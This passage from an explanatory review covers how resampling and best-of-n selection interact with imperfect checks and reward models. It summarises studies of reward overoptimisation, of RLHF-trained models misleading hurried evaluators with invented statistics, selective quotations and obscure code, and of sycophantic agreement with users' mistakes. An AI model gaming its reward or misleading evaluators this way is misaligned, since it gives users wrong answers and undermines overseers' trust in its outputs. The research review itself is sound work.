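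| Who re-examined the passing answers | Wrong, 2 attempts | Wrong, 3–4 attempts | Wrong, 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per band, the rise from 28 to 35 per cent could easily be due to chance. A difference as large as that between 28 and 49 per cent would arise by chance only about once in 400 such studies. The models' estimates are much lower than the mathematicians', but all three sets of figures roughly double from the first band to the last.

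The models probably missed many errors. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared three other language models, including GPT-4o, with human annotators on 453 answers, and none of the three was good at detecting flawed reasoning behind a correct final result. But the mathematicians may also have been stricter than the models. Only one mathematician looked at each answer, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with each other.

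The study counted an answer as wrong if its reasoning was unsound, even when its final result was correct, and such a flaw may not matter to someone who only wants the result. The first band leaves out problems on which both of the first two answers passed, so 28 per cent probably overstates the error rate for easy problems. The study did not measure α and ε separately, so the check may have been more lenient on the problems in the last band.

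An answer that passes this check also may not convince a person. In one of the paper's examples, another model had to find the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2. Its answer turned into strings of unrelated words before stating 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places, and the check accepted it. Any reader would have rejected the working at a glance. In the terms of the earlier model, a check of final results and a person who reads the reasoning can have low shared error.

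Rao and colleagues were studying how to choose answers for training a model, and people may never read those answers. To test the effect of a faulty check, they replaced a fifth of the reference results with 0. Llama-3.1-8B found an answer that matched a false reference in 4.3 per cent of samples with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1 per cent with 16.

### Automatic and manual grading as N grows

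Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap between automatic and manual grades changes with the number of answers generated. They had several models write up to 256 answers to each problem. The problems included 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school pupils. In most tests, a reward model helped choose one answer per problem. The automatic grade depended only on the final result, while human annotators also required sound reasoning. In one answer that passed the automatic grading, the model listed the steps it would take, carried out none of them and stated the correct result.

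Both grades generally rose with N. The manual grade stayed below the automatic one at every N, but the researchers do not report that the gap widened. If the gap stayed the same while automatic accuracy rose, the share of passing answers with unsound reasoning fell a little.

This is consistent with the results of Rao and colleagues because the two studies used the reference result differently. Resampling stops when an answer passes the check, so each further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Wang and colleagues chose one answer without consulting the reference result, then graded it. A larger N therefore provided more answers to choose from, but they still compared only one answer per problem with the reference.

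They also reported pass@N, a measure that works more like resampling and counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers has the correct final result. Under automatic grading, the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct solved far more AIME problems on this measure than when a reward model picked one answer. The difference was much smaller under manual grading, because a larger share of the answers that counted towards pass@N had unsound reasoning.

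Correct answers with flawed reasoning were also more common on harder problem sets, as one would expect if they occur mostly where sound solutions are rare. The rate also depended on the model. On the AIME problems, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of such answers than a general model with 70 billion, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. The human-graded sets were small, and the study included no models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, as most leading models now do.

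## Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Resampling needs a check that passes or fails each answer. Essays and advice usually have no such check, so developers may instead use best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. As n grows, the quality of the chosen answer often rises at first, but it may then fall while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

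### How far selection shifts the answers

Best-of-n sampling changes how often users see each answer without changing the language model. Suppose no two answers tie and a share u of the model's answers score lower than a particular one. Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely to reach the user. With n at 10, the top answer becomes ten times as likely, and one in the middle of the ranking becomes about a fiftieth as likely.

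The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the natural logarithm of that multiple, averaged over the answers that users see. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Ties and repeated answers make it smaller, so the formula gives a maximum. If a model always writes the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is 0.

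Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, which limits the harm from a narrow search. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a higher score than any sound answer. The highest-scoring of ten answers has this flaw about 1 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has it 63 per cent of the time.

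### The rise and fall of true quality

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good the winning answers really are, but paying people to judge enough of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then used each proxy to select the best of n answers and scored the winner with the gold model.

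The gold score first rose with n and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single answer closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula when they had data only for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000.

The next table shows the shape of the curve for an invented proxy whose gain peaks at 100 answers.

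| Answers generated (n) | KL divergence | d | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 56% |

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The answers this proxy scores highest would not be as poor as a randomly chosen answer until n reached about 5 million. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, so a developer who stops early loses little.

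Random error alone can't explain the fall, because in the bell-curve model the winner's expected quality keeps rising with n. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy that has learned to reward length, for example, may pick answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

Larger proxies and proxies with more training data did better. Proxies of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using a larger language model to write the answers made less difference to overoptimisation. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

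No person judged the winning answers in this experiment, so it can't show whether the bad ones would have fooled anyone. It also leaves out errors that people make when they choose between answers for the training data, because the gold model made those choices, which counted as correct by definition.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied how the best n depends on the amount of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). In their theoretical model, the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given question. They proved that the average gain from selection cannot exceed the smaller of σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence, and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

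The second limit is that M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A wider search stops helping when K reaches about ln(pM). Since K is roughly ln n − 1, the number of answers worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

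The gain itself grows much more slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only about 38 per cent. The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. These peaks grew in line with √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

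### When incorrect answers have the wider spread

Gao and colleagues measured quality on a continuous scale, whereas Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada studied problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. If each attempt is correct with probability p, n attempts produce about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n sampling succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one, so its accuracy depends on how quickly the highest score in each group rises as n grows.

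Whether a second answer improves accuracy depends on how typical answers score. Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct, and q the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Going from one answer to two changes the accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above one half. With very many answers, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. Accuracy then usually approaches 100 per cent or zero, depending on which group has the stronger tail. Yano and colleagues prove this for almost any continuous distribution of scores.

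If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the highest of m scores from a group is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m), where μ is the group's mean and σ is its standard deviation. A higher mean adds a fixed amount to the highest score, but a wider spread adds an amount that grows with m. Once m is large enough, the group with the wider spread therefore has the higher top score, however low its mean. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean has the higher top score.

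These two conditions give four possible patterns, or phases. The last column shows how often the means and spreads in Yano and colleagues' data met the conditions for each phase.

| Scores of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones | Accuracy at first | Accuracy with very many answers | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Rises | Approaches 100% | 18% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises | Falls towards 0% | 71% |
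| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls | Recovers towards 100% | 1% |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Falls | Falls towards 0% | 10% |

Overoptimisation occurs when correct answers have the higher mean (μc > μw) but incorrect ones have the wider spread (σw > σc). To estimate when incorrect answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal:

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n).

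Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 259. If the standard deviations differed by 0.4 instead, n* would fall to 23, and if they differed by 0.2, it would rise to about 270,000.

The formula for n* gives only a rough estimate of the best number of answers. The two agreed well in simulations by Yano and colleagues, but they can be far apart. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, that correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and that incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.3. Calculated directly, accuracy peaks at about 71 per cent with around 16 answers, whereas n* is 259. Accuracy is still 64 per cent with 259 answers, and it doesn't fall below the 50 per cent of a single answer until n passes 3,000.

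In this example, a very high score is evidence that the answer is wrong. A score of about 2.4 is the strongest evidence that an answer is correct, favouring that conclusion by 2.7 to 1. A score of 5 favours an incorrect answer by 1.4 to 1, and a score of 6 does so by nearly 5 to 1. Generating more answers raises the winning score past the range where it is good evidence and into the range where it is misleading.

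The formula also leaves out how often the model is right. If only a tenth of the answers in the example were correct, the highest-scoring answer would be correct at most 23 per cent of the time, however many attempts the model made, yet n* would still be 259.

### What real scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from sets of mathematics questions, formal proofs and programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers. To estimate accuracy at each n, the researchers repeatedly drew n of the 10,000 answers and checked whether the highest-scoring one was correct.

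In the three combinations of problem set and language model that the researchers summarise, every reward model gave correct answers a higher average score than incorrect ones. The scores of incorrect answers usually varied more. For example, when the reward model RAMO scored answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school maths problems, correct answers averaged −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and incorrect ones averaged −4.0 with a variance of 1.4. If the scores for a single problem followed normal distributions with these means and variances, n* would be about 22.

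Changing the reward model can reverse the pattern. When the same language model answered a harder set of maths problems, RAMO's scores varied more for incorrect answers, while the scores from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, varied more for correct ones. Both reward models scored the same answers, so the danger of a wide search came from the scoring as much as from the mistakes in the answers.

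The bell curve often fits these scores poorly. For correct answers scored by RAMO, it passed a standard statistical test in only 47 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for a curve that allows for skew. Many of the distributions have a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. A wide spread may then come mainly from very bad answers, which makes it a weaker guide to how high the best incorrect answer will score.

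This may be one reason accuracy rose with n overall, even though 71 per cent of cases met the conditions for overoptimisation. Another is that n* can be too large to matter. If two groups have almost the same spread, incorrect answers may not catch up until n is far larger than a developer would try.

### Stopping before the score misleads

A developer cannot calculate n* directly because nobody has marked which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues estimate it from the scores alone. As new answers arrive, a program fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops the search when the other curve has the wider spread and the number of answers generated has reached the estimated n*. The program always generates at least 32 answers because the theory's approximation is poor for very small searches.

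The next table gives results for three reward models. The stopping rule could end a search at any point between 32 and 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | Problems | Accuracy, 32 answers | Accuracy, 8,192 answers | Accuracy with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | All | 32.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| | With overoptimisation | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | All | 33.5% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
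| | With overoptimisation | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8 billion | All | 31.5% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| | With overoptimisation | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule reduced computation by 28 to 32 per cent for these reward models, with little or no loss of accuracy overall. On problems with overoptimisation, it was roughly twice as accurate as the full search, but stopping at 32 answers would have done much better. Always stopping at 32 would reduce accuracy on the other problems, however, and the rule only partly separates the two kinds of problem.

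One weakness of the rule is that it assumes the better-scoring group is correct. In 11 per cent of cases, incorrect answers had the higher mean. This usually did no harm, because the rule then let the search continue. But in 1.4 per cent of cases, correct answers had the lower mean and the wider spread, so the rule might stop a search that was about to improve. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means would cut these cases to 0.4 per cent, but it would also cut the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71 to 57 per cent.

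The scores also cannot reveal when every answer is wrong. If two mistakes produce two groups of scores, the rule will treat the higher-scoring mistake as correct. Yano and colleagues tested the rule only on problems with checkable answers, so its value for essays or advice is unknown.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach keeps the search wide but lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable on them. This is a form of pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious estimate of each option's value rather than by the best guess.

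Yu and colleagues, whose reward model chose worse maths answers when it had 512 to choose from, tested a pessimistic method they call caution. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. They trained a second, smaller network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers from the same language model as training data. Its predictions are accurate for answers like these but poor for unfamiliar ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score, then picks the answer with the highest result.

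They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also tested it on a harder maths set and on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answer when n was 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

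The last column shows the results of ignoring the score and taking the most familiar answer. This worked best on two of the three tests, which suggests that the method helped mainly by avoiding strange answers rather than picking out good ones. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's accuracy had been 17.3 per cent at the best n, and widening the search eliminated nearly all of it.

The penalty doesn't remove mistakes that the language model makes often, because those mistakes are familiar. It may also rule out a correct answer that uses an unusual approach. Yu and colleagues prove that their method improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling in a simplified setting where quality is a linear function of an answer's features, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Their experiments used a 3-billion-parameter language model, and most used a single reward model.

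### When more answers keep helping

If correct answers have the stronger upper tail, a wider search keeps raising accuracy, though more slowly than a perfect check would. Suppose one attempt in ten is correct. With a perfect check, the chance of failure is 35 per cent after ten attempts and 0.003 per cent after 100. Yano and colleagues show that with a reward model, the error shrinks roughly as a power of n, the number of answers generated. If correct answers' scores have a standard deviation 1.2 times that of incorrect ones, generating ten times as many answers cuts the error to a little over a third of its previous value, ignoring terms that change more slowly.

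Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n sampling against earlier theory, which judged it by the average true quality of the chosen answer and found more complicated methods to be better. Sriraman and Block argue that average quality means little when people only ever compare answers. They instead use the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than an ordinary answer, with ties counting half.

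If a reward model ranked every answer correctly, picking the best of n answers would give a win rate of n/(n + 1), which is 90 per cent with nine answers and 99 per cent with 99. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from a small search. Sriraman and Block prove that if a reward model is right about most pairs of ordinary answers, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate possible in theory.

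A badly chosen n can still ruin the result. A reward model may be right about 99.9 per cent of ordinary answers, but a wide search can find the ones it gets wrong. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that discourages selecting answers the language model would rarely give, and prove that its performance does not decay as n grows. Picking at random from the highest-scoring tenth of answers shows why such a limit can work, because no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely to reach the user, however many answers the model writes.

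### Searching billions of molecules

Drug researchers use a similar selection method with far larger pools. A docking program fits a three-dimensional model of each molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores the fit. Chemists then make some of the highest-scoring molecules and test whether they bind to the protein. This laboratory test is the verifier, and unlike a person's judgment of an answer, its result does not depend on how good the molecule looks.

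Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether a wider search gives better results. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), they docked 1.7 billion molecules against β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and related antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. They had tested 44 molecules from an earlier search of 99 million. The share of tested molecules that worked was twice as high in the larger search, and the successful molecules were more potent.

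This is the opposite of what happens in overoptimisation, probably because better scores went with higher success rates. *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes* reports the same relationship for the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. When the group tested 549 molecules with a range of scores against it, the success rate fell almost steadily as the scores got worse. Where this relationship holds, a larger library supplies more molecules from the score range in which most successes occur.

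The estimate that the success rate doubled is imprecise because 44 tests are too few. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521 molecules, the success rate became stable only once the samples included several hundred. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* describes a similar comparison between searches of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules. The larger search found more potent molecules, but the researchers tested only 34 from the smaller one and called it underpowered.

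According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, the chemists also used more than the score in both β-lactamase searches. They considered only molecules likely to carry a negative charge, because the enzyme binds almost nothing else. This rule came from earlier experiments and would have removed many wrong candidates, however well they scored.

Wider searches produced more false leads among the highest-scoring molecules. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked random subsets of large libraries against three proteins. The scores of the best 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size, but the best score improved faster than the rest. On inspection, many of the top molecules had high scores only because of flaws in the scoring. In a search of 1.3 billion molecules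 against one of the proteins, the σ2 receptor, over 98 of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such errors almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

They explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 has a flaw that takes it to the top of the list. A library of a million would contain ten such molecules, which would take ten of the top 100 places. A library of a billion would contain 10,000, enough to fill all 100. These flaws are hard to find beforehand because they rarely appear in small trial searches, and they differ from one protein to another.

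A larger library can therefore improve the top million molecules while making the top hundred useless, so the docking results don't conflict. Chemists can allow for this because they choose many molecules to test. But best-of-n sampling shows the user only the highest-scoring answer, and such errors are most common among the highest scores.

Lyu and colleagues suggest testing molecules from across the ranked list. In their simulations, they took 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the last 900,000 of the top million. For large libraries, this cut the share of false leads from 100 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. It should sacrifice little in score, because the top million molecules in a search of a billion may have nearly the same scores.

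They also suggest rescoring the top molecules with a different method, which may have rare flaws of its own but probably not the same ones. If each method greatly overrated one molecule in 100,000, and their errors were independent, both would overrate only one in 10 billion. The group tested rescoring on past searches against nine proteins in *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024). It lowered the ranks of high-ranking molecules that did not bind, and had much less effect on those that did.

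## Whether answers selected for approval mislead people more

The reward model that scores a chatbot's answers learned from human ratings, so a person who checks those answers, unlike a laboratory test of a molecule, may share its weaknesses. An answer that a search selects because the model scored it too highly could therefore mislead the person. Or the answer could look absurd, and the person would reject it.

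### Exploits that people notice

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* why a score is easier to exploit than a person. Many scores are simple formulas. ROUGE, for example, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, and earlier researchers who trained a model to raise it got summaries that people could barely read. Training also uses the score directly but does not involve the eventual reader, so an exploit misleads that reader only if it also happens to work on people.

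Reward models trained on human choices share more errors with people than ROUGE does, but not all of them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then had raters make small edits that improved a summary. When the improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. A search that used this reward model would favour long summaries more than readers do, so some of the winning summary's advantage in score would not make readers prefer it.

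The same researchers also trained language models to score well, increasing the strength of the training, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. The ratings rose at first and then fell. With the strongest training, summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less. When the researchers used best-of-n sampling instead, people's preference for the selected summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when selection was based on ROUGE rather than a reward model.

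Less conspicuous exploits may get past a reader. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes best-of-n sampling with a reward model whose training data favoured bold type and lists. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Few readers would reject an answer for containing a list, but these figures measure formatting, not readers' decisions.

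A score can also lose all connection with human judgement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly reversed people's stated preferences between two texts, and they did not notice 91 per cent of the reversals. The ratings used to train a reward model may therefore be less settled than developers assume. When Wu corrupted half the preferences in the training data, choosing the highest-scoring answer was no better than choosing at random, although the winning score kept rising. This resembles the case where ρ is 0.

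### Selection and training

Most of the evidence about people comes from training rather than selection. Best-of-n sampling picks from answers the model might have given anyway, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. A reward model scores the language model's answers, and a training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the language model may write kinds of answers that it would almost never have written before.

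KL divergence measures how far training or selection shifts a model's answers. One of the most strongly trained models in the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues had a divergence of 250 from its starting point. Selection alone could produce such a shift only with at least 10^109 answers to choose from. Results from training can therefore show which features earn high ratings from both a reward model and a person, but they may greatly overstate the effect of selecting among a few dozen answers.

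### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted a language model's wrong answers before and after this kind of training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people roughly 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

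The researchers used 250 questions for each task. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and none saw the same question twice. The researchers had dropped ten recruits from the reading task for poor accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model, so less careful readers might have done worse.

For reading, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

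| Task and reward | False acceptance rate before | After | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Change in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 |

Training rarely made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers more often afterward. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. After the model's task-specific training, evaluators did worse than chance on the reading task.

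Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results either. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the task and reward, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained.

The trained reading model often supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and it contradicted itself less than before training. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to follow and passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the fault easily.

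The programming task also provides a rare measurement of how closely a score follows human verdicts. An evaluator's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether programs passed the two simplest tests, 0.63 with another evaluator's verdicts, and only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. The 0.59 correlation suggests that the tests and the evaluators missed many of the same faults, but it isn't an estimate of ρ, because it includes correct programs, which both tend to accept.

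As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. These models were right more often, and the false acceptance rate rose much less, so training in general was not what made wrong answers so convincing. On the reading task, however, the reward didn't depend on the model's arguments, which remained unconvincing and led many evaluators to choose "unsure". The researchers counted "unsure" as not accepting the answer, so the low rate doesn't mean that evaluators had become good at recognising mistakes.

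### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found major bugs in its code. They argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026) that the bugs may account for much of the effect.

In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

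During training, the language model saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. By its estimate, 86 to 88 per cent did not. On those questions, the language model could still learn to be persuasive but could not learn to be right. When the critics reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

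The code for the programming task similarly limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which cut off about a third of them, and it limited programs to the same length. The tight limit may have encouraged dense code, and hard-to-read code was one of the things that misled evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the longer text, and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50 per cent. They found no evidence for the original claim in the corrected experiment.

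They attribute the original pattern, in which the score rose while accuracy slipped, entirely to the missing and shortened passages, but one of their own tests casts doubt on that. When they reintroduced both faults and kept the new language model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the score rose. Changing the model or the instructions was apparently enough to remove the pattern, though the model learned to answer correctly only with the full passages.

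The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes were. Suppose the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as in the original experiment. Because wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per cent of all answers, people would accept about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions after training, compared with 24 before. Users would be better off overall, even though mistakes had become harder to catch.

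Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since people who rate answers in practice also have limited information. The lead author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues responded that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper does not mention this choice. A table in the paper's appendix does leave the passage out of the reward model's inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so readers could not have recognised the omission as a design choice.

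The faults weaken conclusions about ordinary RLHF more than they weaken premise 3, that some of the same features affect both people's judgments and the scores. A reward model without access to the passage is close to a pure measure of plausibility. Training against it produced wrong answers that people accepted far more often, even though they had the passage and could have checked. That result still stands for hurried readers. It doesn't show what would happen with a reward model that has the information it needs, and the critics think the reported effects are probably much too large.

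The critics consider it clearly true in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in real products whose developers optimised for users' feedback. In another training experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. Empty rhetoric, vague qualifications and unverified claims also became more common. The same answers had higher ratings and more misleading language, which suggests but doesn't prove that they led people to believe something false.

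### Agreement with a user's mistake

Selection among fixed answers can also favour those that tell users what they already believe. Researchers call agreement with a user's mistaken view sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when best-of-n sampling increases it. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer. Choosing the best of n answers changes the rate of agreement by

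n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of U^(n−1). When n is large, U^(n−1) is close to zero for every answer except those near the top of the ranking, so the covariance depends on how common agreement is among the highest-scoring answers.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake, but half of the top-scoring tenth do. If agreement doesn't otherwise depend on score, the highest-scoring answer will agree with the user 38 per cent of the time when it is chosen from 10 answers and 50 per cent of the time when it is chosen from 50. If only 5 per cent of the top tenth agree, the rates are 11 and 5 per cent. Widening the search from one answer to 50 can therefore more than double the rate of agreement or cut it to a quarter, depending on how often the top-scoring answers agree with the user.

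The researchers tested this by adding a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

They then used best-of-n sampling on ordinary answers. As n grew, the chosen answer sided with the mistaken user more often on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The researchers had measured the reward model's bias on answers from a different language model, so the bias predicted results on data it had not been measured on. A wider search improved the answers on most questions but made them worse on a substantial minority.

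Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who rate answers. They cite earlier work that found people tend to favour answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception may reward an answer that repeats it. If they are right, a reward model trained on such ratings would make the same errors as its users. The experiment counted how often answers agreed with the user but did not test whether users accepted them.

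### Predicting human ratings under gentle selection

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proposed a way to predict how much people's ratings will improve before a developer selects for a score. If K is the KL divergence that the selection produces, the average rating rises by approximately

A√K + BK.

A is large when texts with high scores also tend to have high human ratings. If A is positive and B is negative, the improvement slows as selection becomes stronger. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form to a simulated judge. The formula with A and B instead follows from a mathematical argument about weak selection, and the researchers tested it on human ratings.

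They took existing sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the texts in each set, then predicted how the average rating of the rest would change if they gave more weight to high-scoring texts. In one test on summaries, one person's ratings served as the score and other people's ratings as the measure of quality. With K at 0.10, the average rating rose by 0.215, and the prediction was off by 0.017 on average, or by 0.031 without B. When GPT-4o supplied the scores instead, the rating rose by only 0.068, and the error was 0.012.

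These predictions cover much weaker selection than developers normally use. Choi and colleagues mostly checked their formula for K up to 0.10, although some tests on summaries went up to 0.20. Choosing the better of two answers already gives a K of up to 0.193. Of the 2,101 cases of best-of-n sampling they examined, with n from 2 to 64, only four had a K of 0.10 or less. They make no forecast for stronger selection than they checked, where ratings may level off or fall.

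Even an accurate forecast of ratings would not show whether selection misleads people, because a persuasive error can raise a summary's rating if raters miss it. To separate persuasion from quality, researchers need questions with known answers, as in the reading and programming tasks.

### The strength of the direct evidence

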